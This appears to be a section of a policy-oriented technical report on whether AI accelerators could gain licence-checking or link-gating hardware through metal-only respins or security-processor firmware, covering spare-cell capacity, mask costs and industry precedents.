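Companies keep their data on faults and repairs confidential, so for years the public literature on inserting spare cells consisted of patents without measurements. Chang, Markov and Bertacco (2008) published the first experimental comparison in *Reap What You Sow*. They reported that spare cells could make up as much as 1% of the cells in processors of the time. For their tests, they laid out ten circuits of 67 to about 100,000 cells in an already old 0.18-micrometre process.

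They began by measuring which types of spare cell were most useful. They simulated each circuit with up to a few thousand inputs and recorded the string of 0s and 1s on every wire. Then they picked a wire at random, collected the strings from all gates within 40 micrometres of its driver, and counted how often a single extra gate could turn some of these strings into another of them. A high score means one spare can often produce a needed signal. They chose the 40-micrometre limit because they expected wires to more distant cells to be too slow.

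Scores were high in the sections of a processor that fetch and decode instructions, and low in the section that does arithmetic. Control signals tend to combine the same few conditions, so one is often similar to another, whereas the first and last bits of a sum have little in common. This makes it easier to add a gating hook late, because the hook attaches to control signals, but harder to spread licence-checking blocks through the computing logic. Chang, Markov and Bertacco recommend putting more spare cells in control logic, where most processor faults occur, so arithmetic units may have few.

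They then compared three ways of placing the spares, which made up about 4% of each circuit. In each trial they chose one to six connected cells, designed an equivalent replacement, built it from nearby spares and measured the added delay. Single spares placed on a regular grid before the working cells added the least delay, 37% less than spares scattered into leftover gaps and 17% less than islands of nine spares. The grid made the original wiring 0.9% longer. Splitting up the islands helps because it shortens the average distance to the nearest spare. With the total number of spares unchanged, replacing clusters of 16 with single cells cuts that distance by a factor of four, the square root of 16.

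All of these gains come from very small repairs. Chang, Markov and Bertacco warn that a significant change in function can need so many spare cells that a metal repair becomes "difficult or even impossible". They left such changes out of the study. They also left flip-flops out of their comparison of cell types, though a licence-checking block needs many of them.

### Matching a patch to the available cells

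Each gate in a patch needs a suitable spare close to its connections, and several gates may need the same one. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2009) treat this as a matching problem in *Matching-Based Minimum-Cost Spare Cell Selection for Design Changes*, and also try to limit spending on new masks. In all five industrial designs they tested, the new masks cost less with their program than with an automated version of the usual manual method.

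Configurable cells remove the question of type but raise a new one, because a large cell needs several adjacent free tiles. Suppose a row has k adjacent free tiles and the library contains cells of m different sizes, s₁ to sₘ. The row can hold z₁ cells of the first size, z₂ of the second and so on, provided that

s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + sₘzₘ ≤ k.

Chang, Jiang and Chang estimate the number of possible combinations by the volume of the region that satisfies this inequality, and call the result aliveness. The volume is kᵐ / (m! × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ), or k³/72 for sizes of 1, 2 and 6 tiles. Ten adjacent free tiles have an aliveness of 13.9, but two separate gaps of five tiles have a combined aliveness of only 3.5, and neither can hold a six-tile flip-flop.

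Their software prepares several versions of each patch, then chooses versions and locations for all the patches together. It maximises a weighted sum of aliveness and free wiring capacity, and limits the number of connections into each group of tiles to avoid congestion. In tests on five industrial designs, a version for timing repairs removed every violation. An older method that handled gates one at a time left violations in three of the designs, because early choices had used up tiles that later gates needed.

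### From 31 cells to several thousand gates

Petit and Challier report a real repair about the size of a gating hook. After the base layers of a 65 nm automotive chip were final, engineers replaced a small module with 25 configurable logic cells and added six flip-flops, one on each of the new module's inputs.

They also measured how much configurable area a design might contain. In one 40 nm subsystem, they filled half of the free space with configurable cells, which covered 11.6% of the core area. Groups of at least 32 adjacent sites, large enough for any cell in their library, covered 6.87% of the core. They describe this as the share that a metal change could ideally modify. The remaining two-fifths of the configurable area lay in smaller fragments.

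A change to the polynomials in one step of the AES encryption standard required a patch of some 5,000 gates in a 50,000-gate encryption circuit. Standard cells freed by the change supplied 15% of the patch, and configurable cells supplied the rest. Part of this capacity was available only because the new logic replaced old logic. A verification block replaces nothing, so it would free few cells.

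Shah also found that ordinary ECO tools placed blocks of thousands of gates badly and could not build a full clock tree for them, and that Synopsys's tool crashed above a certain size. Shah instead laid out the new block separately with the normal design flow, using only configurable cells on the same grid as those already on the chip. Shah then placed the finished block over a reserved area of configurable filler and used the ECO tool only to connect it to the rest of the chip. A comparison of the layouts before and after found no differences in the layer that forms the transistors' gates, but 536,685 in one metal layer.

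In simulation, a 12,000-gate design built from configurable cells used 75% more area and 60% more dynamic power (the power used in switching) than one built from standard cells. Shah expected a complete cell library to reduce these figures to 35% and 30%. Thus, 9,000 gates are not too many for a metal-only change if the chip has a suitable continuous area, which scattered repair cells do not provide.

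### How many gates lie within reach

Chip companies do not seem to have published how much spare logic their accelerators contain, so this section uses a rough estimate. The estimate uses the H100's 80 billion transistors and a die area of about 814 square millimetres. It assumes that each gate has four transistors, that gates are spread evenly across the die and that 1% of them are spares. The die area is plausible for such a large chip, and using the maximum of 858 square millimetres would lower the estimated densities by only about 5%.

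- The chip has the equivalent of 20 billion gates, or about 24.6 million per square millimetre.
- One per cent of that is about 246,000 spare gates per square millimetre.
- A circle with a radius of 40 micrometres covers about 0.005 square millimetres and contains roughly 1,200 spare gates.
- Collecting 9,000 spare gates takes about 0.037 square millimetres, a square roughly 190 micrometres wide.

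The 1% figure could be too high or too low. The NXP chip had 44,500 spares and about 2.9 million flip-flops. Cautiously assuming it had at least as many other cells, spares made up less than 0.8% of the total. Chang, Jiang and Chang give 2 to 5% of chip area as the normal range for ordinary spares, compared with 0.5 to 1% for the configurable arrays they tested. If spares took up 5% of the area, about 6,200 spare gates would lie within 40 micrometres, and a square 86 micrometres wide would hold 9,000.

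Configurable fillers could provide about as many gates. If usable cells covered 6.87% of the area, as in the 40 nm subsystem, and had the 75% area penalty that Shah measured, the circle would contain about 4,900 gates. But no comparable coverage figure seems to be public for a FinFET process or for nanosheets, the stacked transistors replacing FinFETs. A densely packed accelerator may have much less free space than the subsystem.

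### Why fewer gates would be usable

The 40-micrometre range comes from a 0.18-micrometre process. Newer processes have faster gates but thinner wires with more resistance, so a repair to full-speed logic has to use gates that are closer. The number of gates within range is proportional to the square of the distance, so a 10-micrometre range covers 77 gates instead of 1,200.

A licence-checking block on a slow clock can use longer internal wires, because signals have 10 nanoseconds to arrive at 100 MHz. The delay of a wire without buffers grows with the square of its length, so a 190-micrometre wire has about 23 times the delay of a 40-micrometre one. Buffers reduce the delay, but they also have to come from the spares.

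Memory also distorts the calculation, because it packs transistors more tightly than logic does and its arrays contain no spare gates. If memory held half of the transistors in a third of the area, for example, the logic would be a quarter less dense than average, and the 1,200 gates would fall to about 930.

Flip-flops may run out before gates do, because an elliptic-curve calculation has to hold several long numbers at once. If it holds six 163-bit numbers, the block needs 978 flip-flops for them and 128 for the nonce, or about 1,100 in all. If each spare module contains one flip-flop and totals 15 gate equivalents, the 40-micrometre circle would contain about 80 flip-flops, and collecting 1,100 would take a square 260 micrometres wide instead of 190. Configurable cells help only where enough tiles are adjacent. Chang, Jiang and Chang used arrays of three rows with ten tiles each. Each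 row has room for one six-tile flip-flop, so the block would need about 370 arrays for its flip-flops alone.

Wiring is probably the hardest constraint. A block of 9,000 two-input gates has about 27,000 pins to connect, in a region where the chip's existing signals already occupy most of the tracks. *ECOLogic* (2025), which proposes on-chip reconfigurable logic as an alternative, says that repairs beyond the capacity of the spare cells often cause congestion or timing violations. It also describes metal-configurable cells as inadequate for complex or frequent updates.

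### Which blocks could fit

The table shows how large a region each block would have to draw its gates from at each of the two densities. The figures are based on an assumed 100 gates for the hook and, as before, half a percent of an H100's transistors for the guarantee processor.

| Block | Gates | Width of square with 1% spare cells | Width of square with fillers as dense as in the 40 nm subsystem |
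|---|---|---|---|
| Gating hook | 100 | 20 micrometres | 10 micrometres |
| Licence-checking block | 9,000 | 190 micrometres | 97 micrometres |
| Licence-checking block with a 256-bit signature circuit | 17,000 | 260 micrometres | 130 micrometres |
| Guarantee processor | 100 million | 20 millimetres | 10 millimetres |

A gating hook is realistic on a chip with normal repair reserves, because it is about the size of the automotive repair and attaches to the kind of logic where spares are most useful. A hook with a 16-bit counter would need 16 flip-flops, and even that many might be hard to find within a few tens of micrometres on a new process.

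Scattered spares are unlikely to be enough for a 9,000-gate licence-checking block, even though the whole die would have far more than 9,000 of them. Dense configurable filler in a quiet part of the chip might hold one block, but the layout would be awkward and the clock slow. Petrie's 10,000 blocks would need 90 million gates, or 45% of all the spares on a die with a spare density of 1%. Engineers could not wire that many and still have spares for repairs.

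The guarantee processor would use half of the chip's spare gates, drawn from half of the chip's area. That rules it out, whether or not it could access the accelerator's data.

### What metal can and cannot supply

The base layers limit which kinds of component can be built, as well as how many. Synopsys lists logic gates, multiplexers, flip-flops, latches and fillers in the kit of configurable cells it sells, but no memory arrays or fuses. Flip-flops can replace a very small memory, but at six tiles per bit, one kilobyte would take about 49,000 tiles. A programmable processor would therefore have to use memory already on the chip.

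A fuse records a bit permanently through a physical change, which requires a dedicated structure and programming circuit. Without access to existing fuses, a late block cannot store a secret or an identity number that differs from chip to chip. The blocks in Petrie's design need neither. Digital spare cells also cannot form precise analogue sensors for temperature, voltage or current, because they lack the necessary components. A late block could measure power only by reading a sensor that the chip already has.

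Designers can wire the public key into the metal layers by connecting each bit to a fixed 1 or 0. The key then needs no storage, but every chip made with those masks has the same key, and changing it means buying new masks.

Metal wiring can also connect an odd number of spare inverters into a ring oscillator, with a flip-flop to sample it. Engineers would have to test the random bits on fabricated chips, because the wires between scattered inverters and the activity of neighbouring circuits affect the timing. If the oscillator synchronised with a nearby clock, the nonces could repeat, and an owner could reuse an old licence.

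## Making new metal masks while keeping the transistor layers

After engineers find enough spare logic for an edit, the company needs a metal-only respin to put the edit into silicon. For an accelerator, the new masks are cheap compared with the revenue at stake, and delay is the larger expense. The length of the delay depends mostly on the lowest layer the edit changes.

### From an approved edit to a new stepping

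Suppose a company wants to add a gating hook made from a spare flip-flop and a spare AND gate.

1. Engineers choose which layers may change. Each changed layer needs at least one new mask, and the factory can use only wafers that have not yet reached the lowest changed layer.
2. They make the edit with the base layers locked, then check timing and layout rules. The design-software company Siemens, in Siemens' *A cure for ECO headaches?*, warns that this often takes several attempts. Software can reduce the number of changed layers by reusing idle wires and the dummy metal that fills empty areas.
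3. They confirm that the base layers match the existing masks and change the chip's revision number so that software can recognise the new stepping.
4. The mask maker adjusts the shapes to compensate for blurring during exposure, then writes and inspects each new mask.
5. The factory runs wafers through the lowest changed layer and everything above it.
6. The manufacturer packages the chips and tests them. For a gating hook, the tests must include the state of the link at power-on.
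7. The company qualifies the new stepping, sends customers a change notice and starts shipping.

A revision takes "a few months" for masks, wafers and packaging, according to *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a mid-2022 article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Two practices that save time

Design teams often split the original tape-out in two, sending the factory the base layers first and the metal layers later, according to *Marker Layer to Facilitate Mask Build with Interactive Layers* (Aton, Baldwin and Pitts, 2013), a Texas Instruments patent. The factory can then make the base masks and start the first wafers while engineers finish the wiring, so some of the wiring work no longer delays first silicon.

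Between the two deliveries, a company can add a gating hook cheaply. The transistors are fixed, but the metal masks have not been made yet, so an edit that uses spare cells requires no extra masks. The company has roughly as long as the factory takes to make the base masks and form the transistors, minus the time needed to make the first metal masks.

The contacts beneath the first metal layer complicate the split. Texas Instruments moved contacts to change the function of its ECO cells, so it wanted to deliver the contact pattern late. But from the 90 nm process onwards, the contact positions also affect the mask for the transistors' gates, because the adjustments that compensate for blurring depend on them. Without a workaround, the factory could not make the gate mask until the wiring was finished. The inventors therefore include a marker layer in the first delivery, showing every place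 where a contact might go. A verification block built from such cells could use only the contact positions that designers had marked in advance.

The other practice is to stop some wafers before the first metal layer and store them until engineers have tested first silicon. If the chip needs a metal repair, the factory finishes those wafers with the new masks, so the respin doesn't include base-layer processing. But the company has to pay for the wafers early, and it loses them if the repair needs new transistors. Wafers held just before the first metal layer also already have their contacts, so they can't be used for repairs with configurable cells that need new ones.

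In volume production, a company may not need to set wafers aside, because the factory already has wafers at every stage.

The table gives the estimated time left once the new masks are ready. The estimates use the earlier figures of 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced wafer and 4 to 8 weeks for assembly and test. They assume that the base layers take half the wafer time and that a change to the upper metal layers starts three-quarters of the way through it.

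| Wafers available | Wafer processing left | With assembly and test |
|---|---|---|
| New wafers from the start | 14 to 20 weeks | 18 to 28 weeks |
| Wafers stopped before the first metal layer | 7 to 10 weeks | 11 to 18 weeks |
| Wafers stopped before the upper metal layers | 3.5 to 5 weeks | 7.5 to 13 weeks |

The middle row fits SemiAnalysis's figure of a "few months". Splitting the tape-out doesn't shorten any of these times, because the base masks already exist by the time of a respin.

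### The number and price of masks

SemiAnalysis counts more than 60 lithography layers in a leading process, each with its own mask. In *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a 2026 panel discussion in Semiconductor Engineering, Aki Fujimura of the mask-software company D2S recalls totals of over 100 masks in some cases before extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography came in at around 7 nm. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, so one mask can print a pattern that used to need two or three. That may account for much of the gap between the two counts, but neither source gives separate figures for 5, 3 and 2 nm.

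SemiAnalysis puts the price of a full mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes from 90 to 45 nm, over $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and about $40 million at 3 nm. The last figure agrees with the "tens of millions" that Wong and colleagues give for an advanced set. A 5 nm set presumably falls between the 7 and 3 nm prices, perhaps at around $20 million if the price doubled at each step. A 2 nm set probably costs at least as much as a 3 nm one. The 5 nm estimate is an interpolation and the 2 nm estimate is a guess, so a company budgeting for a respin would need a quote from its factory.

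A respin may cost less per mask than the original set. An anonymous commenter on the SemiAnalysis article argues that writing an advanced mask takes only a day or two of machine time and that a correction usually leaves 99% of the pattern unchanged. If so, most of the original cost lies in the checks and corrections that engineers make before the first set. The commenter cites no data, but the distinction between the cost of preparing a mask and the cost of writing it is plausible. Even a small edit to a mask still requires the factory to make a whole new one.

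Dividing $40 million by 60 to 100 masks gives an average of $400,000 to $670,000 each. Five new masks would cost $2 million to $3.3 million, and 20 would cost $8 million to $13 million. Masks for the lowest metal layers cost more than the average because their patterns are finer, and masks for the thick upper layers cost less.

### Whether the saving has shrunk

One objection to metal-only respins is that they save less than they used to, because the lowest metal layers now need masks nearly as fine as those for the transistors. Some evidence supports this. In the Qualcomm patent described earlier, the number of masks for the lowest metal layer doubled from a 14 nm process to a 10 nm one. SemiAnalysis also says revisions generally need new masks for the critical layers, at very high cost.

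EUV has since reduced the number of exposures, but its masks are expensive. Glen Scheid, an operations manager at the memory maker Micron, says in the Semiconductor Engineering discussion that EUV materials are still expensive relative to total cost. The next version, high-NA EUV, prints finer patterns but exposes only half the usual area at a time. A large accelerator die would need two masks for each layer printed this way, with the two images stitched together on the wafer.

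Whether the saving has shrunk also depends on how it is measured. Let P be the price of a full mask set, b the share of that price spent on base layers, and u the share spent on metal layers that the edit leaves alone. A metal-only respin then saves (b + u)P. For an edit that changes every metal layer, u is zero and the saving is bP. Suppose b was 60% at 28 nm, where a set cost $1 million, and is 40% at 3 nm, where it costs $40 million. The saving has fallen from 60% to 40% of the set's price but risen from $0.6 million to $16 million. (The values of b are invented for illustration.)

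The objection is therefore right about the share saved by edits that reach the lowest metal layers, but it is much weaker for edits confined to the upper layers, where u is large. It also does not account for time. A company that has held wafers back still saves weeks by not making the transistors again.

### Cells that confine a change to one or two layers

Cell designers have tried to allow edits without changing most of the fine masks. The patent application *Engineering Change Order (ECO) Cell Architecture and Implementation* (2019) describes a filler cell whose function engineers can set by changing only one or two mask levels.

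In this cell, the power and ground lines run across the lowest metal layer. Short connections beneath that layer bring power and ground to two inner tracks, close to the transistors. Engineers can make the cell an inverter, a NAND gate or a NOR gate without changing the transistor masks, by choosing where to place the vias between the transistors and the tracks. With the same masks, two neighbouring cells can form a decoupling capacitor or supply a constant 0 or 1.

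Higher layers determine the Qualcomm cell's function, so the factory can use wafers further through production. The 2019 cell needs changes near the bottom of the metal stack, so the factory has to hold wafers at an earlier stage, and the new masks are among the finest in the stack.

Either design limits only the masks needed to turn transistors into a gate, which must still be wired to the rest of the circuit. A gating hook might need changes to only two or three wiring layers if its spares are close to the signal it controls. A licence-checking block has so many pins to connect that it would probably change most of the lower and middle wiring layers, so the special cells would save few masks.

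### Power wiring on the back of the wafer

On most chips, power lines and signal wires share the front of the wafer. Some new processes, including Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16, move much of the power wiring to the back. The factory first builds the transistors and the front wiring. It then bonds the front to a second wafer for support, thins the original wafer from behind and adds the power lines there.

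This order of work suggests two effects on late edits, though these are inferences and not results from reported respins. Moving the power lines to the back frees tracks on the front, which should make it easier to connect a late block. But wafers held before the first metal layer have more steps left, because they still need bonding, thinning and back-side wiring.

Configurable cells also need a new design for back-side power, because the 2019 cell takes its power from lines on the front. The new cell's supply connections would need to be in place before the edit, or the respin would have to change masks for the back as well.

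Testing an edit with a focused ion beam gets harder too, because the support wafer covers the signal wires on one side and power metal covers the transistors on the other.

### What companies have changed with new metal

Intel's 2011 chipset repair shows how fast a metal change can be. The Intel 6 Series chipset, which connected a PC's processor to its disks and other devices, had disk ports that could degrade over the years. *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (The Register, 2011) reported that the flaw was only in the upper metal layers. Intel kept the masks for the lower layers and could correct many chips already in production.

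Intel confirmed the flaw in late January. On 9 February it issued a change notice, summarised by TechPowerUp (2011), for a "minor metal layer change" that Intel said would not affect functionality. The new stepping, B3, was to ship from 14 February, about three weeks after Intel confirmed the flaw, which is much less than a full wafer cycle. The old 65 nm process helped, and a chipset is far simpler to package than an accelerator.

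Intel expected full volume to return in April. It estimated that the fault would cut first-quarter revenue by $300 million and that repairing and replacing affected products would cost $700 million. The repair and replacement cost arose because faulty chips had already reached computer makers. A company that adds a verification block to later chips would not face a similar cost unless a government also required it to replace the earlier ones. The fix to the chip added no function, so it is evidence of how quickly new metal masks can change a chip, but not of how much logic they can add.

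The public record is less clear about Nvidia's repair of Blackwell, a leading accelerator. In August 2024, Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024) reported a change to the "Blackwell GPU mask" to increase yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the earnings call that "there were no functional changes necessary", as Quartz reported. He later said that the chip worked but a design flaw had lowered the yield, and called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault", according to Reuters' *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (2024).

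Nvidia did not say which layers it changed. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) repeats rumours that the company redesigned the top few metal layers, the bumps that connect the die to its package, and the small bridge dies that link Blackwell's two main dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4*, a reported cause was that parts of the package expanded by different amounts as they heated up, and warped.

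The length of the delay is also uncertain. CRN cites reports of three months or more. Nvidia had shipped samples by the end of July 2024 and scheduled the production ramp to begin in its fourth fiscal quarter, which started in late October. Fortune (2024) noted that this still met the company's earlier promise of shipments in the second half of the year. Patel and colleagues call the redesign a primary cause but also describe a shortage of packaging capacity, so new masks may not account for the whole delay.

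Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the quarter that ended in July 2024, a drop worth about $1 billion on revenue of $30 billion. Nvidia attributes it mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material and to a higher share of new products, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Whatever the split, the wasted material probably cost far more than the new masks. The case shows that Nvidia will change masks on a flagship chip shortly before production, but it made this change to repair the chip. If the reports about the top layers are right, the change would also have been a poor opportunity to add logic, because connecting spare gates usually means changing lower wiring layers, unless designers have already brought the gates' pins up to the top.

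Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is the only one of the three that gained new functions. It is a microcontroller, a small processor for electronic devices, that sells for about a dollar. The launch version, A2, came out in August 2024. Its replacement, A4, followed on 29 July 2025, according to CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025). In *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, Raspberry Pi calls the change a "metal spin" because it modified only wiring layers.

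The new metal corrected a leaking input circuit and changed the logic around the one-time-programmable memory, which can store secrets. It also rewrote the boot ROM, the permanent program that runs when the chip starts. The wiring of such a ROM determines each stored bit, so new metal can replace the program without adding a transistor. The new program fixes three vulnerabilities found by outsiders whom the company had invited to attack the chip, and it adds defences against future attacks. A picture of the die marking every difference between A2 and A4 shows the boot ROM as a dense block of changes.

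This is the closest precedent for a verification block, because Raspberry Pi added security functions by changing only the metal layers. But the added functions are instructions for an existing processor and had to fit into an existing ROM. The company did not fix other faults where a workaround existed and a repair would have meant reimplementing the whole design. It also did not fix a weakness in the memory array that had allowed an attacker to read some of the stored data.

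Raspberry Pi used an intermediate stepping, A3, to qualify some of the fixes, and planned to use about 30,000 of these chips in its own boards. The year between A2 and A4 includes the time spent finding the faults, so the respin itself took less time than that.

Large processors can go through many more steppings. By mid-2022, Intel had made 12 steppings of its Sapphire Rapids server chip, from A0 to E5, according to SemiAnalysis. If the letters and numbers follow the usual convention, four of the 11 revisions changed the base layers and seven changed only metal. The chip first ran in June 2020, so a new stepping appeared about every two months on average. SemiAnalysis attributes the many steppings to poor testing at Intel and says that Nvidia often needs less than a year to get a chip ready. A company that tests well makes fewer steppings, so it has fewer chances to add a verification block.

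### The price of a respin and of a lost quarter

According to Nvidia's accounts, its data-centre computing products brought in $22.6 billion in the quarter of the Blackwell repair, or about $250 million a day. At that rate, revenue from these products would cover a complete $40 million mask set in less than four hours and 20 new metal masks in about one hour. Nvidia's data-centre business has grown a great deal since, so the cost of masks now matters even less to it. In the Semiconductor Engineering discussion, Germain Fenger of Synopsys says more generally that mask cost is less important for leading-edge, high-performance chips than for products with very low margins.

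A one-quarter slip would cost Nvidia less than the full $22.6 billion, because customers can keep buying the previous generation and many will wait for the new one. In 2024, Nvidia expected shipments of its older Hopper accelerators to increase in the second half of its fiscal year. Patel and colleagues also expected extra Hopper sales to partly offset the Blackwell delay. Nvidia forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue for the first quarter of the ramp, which is a better guide to how much a slip would postpone.

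The net loss is hard to estimate, but even a small one could exceed the price of the masks. A permanent loss of 0.18% of the quarter's data-centre computing revenue would equal the $40 million price of a full mask set. A loss of 1% would be $226 million, enough for more than five sets.

A respin does not have to delay sales. A company can keep selling the old stepping while it qualifies the new one, as Raspberry Pi did. Intel stopped shipments because its chipset was faulty, but an accelerator without a verification block still works. Its maker would lose sales only if a rule barred it from selling such chips before the new stepping was ready. Allowing those sales would remove most of the cost of delay, but more chips would reach customers without the block.

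Adding the block to a respin the company already needs costs least when both changes use the same layers. If the repair changes only the top three metal layers and the block needs changes to the lowest ones, the company has to buy many more masks. It also has to use wafers from an earlier stage of manufacturing, which could add about a month by the estimates above.

Masks can be a serious expense for a small company. SemiAnalysis worked with start-ups that spent $50 million to $75 million on a 7 nm chip, including design and software. A second full mask set, at over $10 million, would add at least 13 to 20% to that budget. Twenty new metal masks at the average price would add between $2 million and $3.3 million.

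## Using the security processor already on the chip

A metal-layer change can add a gating hook, but checking a signed licence takes thousands of gates, and few chips have that many to spare. Current accelerators already contain a processor that checks signatures, so new firmware could check the licence without any new circuit. Firmware can also be updated on chips that customers already own. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from an American security think tank, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that operating licences would need.

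### How a chip checks its firmware and proves its identity

Most security subsystems start a chip with some version of a process called secure boot. At power-on, the security processor runs a short program from the boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. This program loads the next piece of firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature on it against a public key, or a fingerprint of one, held in the ROM or in fuses. The firmware runs only if the signature is valid, and each piece then checks the next.

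Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Rollback protection blocks it by comparing the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in secure memory, as Petrie and Aarne explain. Fuses are suited to storing this minimum because nobody can restore a blown fuse. But each increase uses up more fuses, so the manufacturer can raise the minimum only a limited number of times.

For attestation, the chip also needs its own private key and a certificate from the manufacturer. Nvidia described its version in a May 2026 post on Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. Software on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which are signed using certificates on the device. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values created when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass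 means the chip is genuine and runs firmware Nvidia recognises, though that firmware may still have faults.

Fleet Intelligence monitors the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only on the last two. Hopper's exclusion is a limit of the service, not necessarily of the hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have already demonstrated attestation-based location checks with the H100, a Hopper chip.

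AMD's MI300 accelerators use a scheme called DICE, according to the news site Parameter. The chip combines a built-in secret with a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware to derive a new secret for that firmware, then hides the built-in secret until the next reset. Each piece of firmware does the same for the next. Altered firmware therefore gets different keys and cannot sign as the original firmware. Either company's scheme could give a licensing authority a signed statement that ties one chip to the firmware it is running.

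### A licence check in firmware

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a manufacturer could write firmware for existing accelerators that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS proposes an early version for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. The steps below are one way to do it, using the nonce and allowance from Petrie's hardware off-switch.

1. At power-on, the boot ROM checks the firmware's signature and version. The firmware sets the allowance to zero and keeps the computing units idle.
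2. The security processor generates a nonce and signs it together with the chip's identity and firmware version.
3. The owner passes this message to the licensing authority, over a network or on a disk.
4. The authority checks the message, looks up the chip in its records and signs a licence containing the chip's identity, the nonce and an allowance.
5. The firmware checks the licence with the authority's public key, which is part of the signed firmware. If the identity and nonce match, it erases the nonce so that nobody can load the same licence twice.
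6. The firmware raises the allowance, lets the computing units start and lowers the allowance as the chip runs.
7. When the allowance nears zero, the firmware asks for a new licence. At zero, it lets current work finish and refuses to start more.

Time is the easiest thing to count. A 30-day licence is about 2.6 million seconds, which fits in a 22-bit number. Counting arithmetic operations would measure use more closely, but the firmware would need access to reliable performance counters.

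It is safer for the firmware to discard any unused allowance at power-off and require a new licence at every start. If it saved the allowance in a flash memory chip on the board, an owner could copy the memory, use up the allowance and then write the old copy back. The authority could handle the load of issuing new licences. A site with 100,000 accelerators and 30-day licences would need about 2.3 licences a minute on average. After a power cut it would need 100,000 at once, but a server that signs 1,000 a second could issue them in under two minutes.

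Getting the firmware onto chips already sold is harder. Rollback protection stops an owner from returning to an older version but doesn't force anyone to install a newer one. Nvidia could make new drivers or technical support depend on the update, which would get ordinary customers to install it but not a smuggler who runs the chips offline with old software. The check is stronger on chips that leave the factory with the new firmware installed and the minimum allowed version raised. These factory changes require no new masks, so a manufacturer could begin with chips already in production.

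### What the existing processors can see and control

Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, according to Petrie and Aarne. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the host computer and reportedly has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The GPU System Processor may not be the processor that protects the keys, and the designs are proprietary.

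| Function | What firmware could do | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity and firmware version | Already does so on current chips | Nothing |
| Estimate location | Sign replies to servers that time the response | Trusted servers near the data centre |
| Require a licence | Check the licence and refuse to start work | A reliable way to stop the chip |
| Count computation | Add up readings from performance counters | Access to the counters, and proof that they are accurate |
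| Limit traffic between chips | Slow or close the links | A control signal from the processor to the links |
| Check what a training run contains | Inspect samples at best | Bandwidth and computing power |

The location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server there. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so the test can show that a chip is close but not that it is far away. The measured time includes signing, so if signing takes 5 milliseconds, the radius grows by 750 kilometres.

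Another computer near the server cannot answer in the chip's place unless someone has extracted the chip's private key. This is the main advantage over looking up the internet address a message comes from.

The task in the last row of the table needs far more hardware. Nvidia's figures for the processor's speed are not public, but assuming a small processor reads 8 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz, it takes in 8 gigabytes a second. Forty such processors doing nothing else could read only about a tenth of the traffic between an H100 and its memory, and they would also have to interpret it. New firmware therefore cannot turn the security subsystem into a full guarantee processor.

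If software on the host computer reports the chip's power use or activity, an owner who controls that computer can alter the report. To prevent this, the security processor would have to read the value directly and sign it on the chip.

### Combining the processor with a gating hook

If the security processor can check a licence but has no signal to close the links to other chips, a metal-only respin could add gating logic at each link, controlled by the licence firmware. This avoids having to find 9,000 spare gates for the cryptography, which runs on the existing processor. No published proposal appears to describe this combination, so the parts and sizes below are estimates.

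| Part of the hook | Purpose | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Permission bit that resets to 0 | Keeps the link closed until the firmware opens it | 1 flip-flop |
| Gate on the signal that starts a transfer | Blocks new transfers without cutting off current ones | 1 gate |
| Connection to the security processor | Lets that processor, and no other, set the bit | One wire to a few dozen gates |
| Synchroniser | Carries the bit safely between two clocks | 2 flip-flops |
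| Countdown timer | Clears the bit if the firmware stops renewing it | 16 flip-flops and about 100 gates |
| Return wire | Lets the firmware confirm that the hook has responded | A few gates |

Without the timer, an attacker could wait for the firmware to open the link and then crash the security processor, leaving the link open until the next reset. A 16-bit timer that counts milliseconds runs out after about 65 seconds, so the firmware would have to renew permission about once a minute.

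The connection between the security processor and the hook is the least certain part. Processors usually control other circuits by writing to numbered addresses over a shared internal bus. If the security processor already has a control register with an unused bit, engineers can run a wire from that bit to the hook. If not, they have to use spare cells to build a circuit that recognises a new address and rejects writes from other processors. The wire may have to cross much of the die, but the signal changes so rarely that a slow path is acceptable.

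If the permission bit starts with the link open, an attacker can keep it open by stopping the licence firmware from running. If the link starts closed, the chip cannot use it with older firmware, so the company has to release the hook and the new firmware together. The company must also permanently disable factory test access before selling the chip, because anyone who can load values through the scan chain can set the permission bit directly.

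Whether an accelerator needs the hook at all depends on facts that manufacturers keep confidential:

- which processors can already stop the computing units or the links
- whether the security processor has an unused control bit
- how many spare flip-flops lie near the link controllers
- how much memory is free for licence firmware
- how many fuses remain for raising the minimum version

If the GPU System Processor can already close the links, new firmware could enforce a licence without changing the metal layers. A hook would still be useful if the host's driver can influence the GPU System Processor, because it would give final control over the links to the processor that holds the keys.

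### Fleet Intelligence

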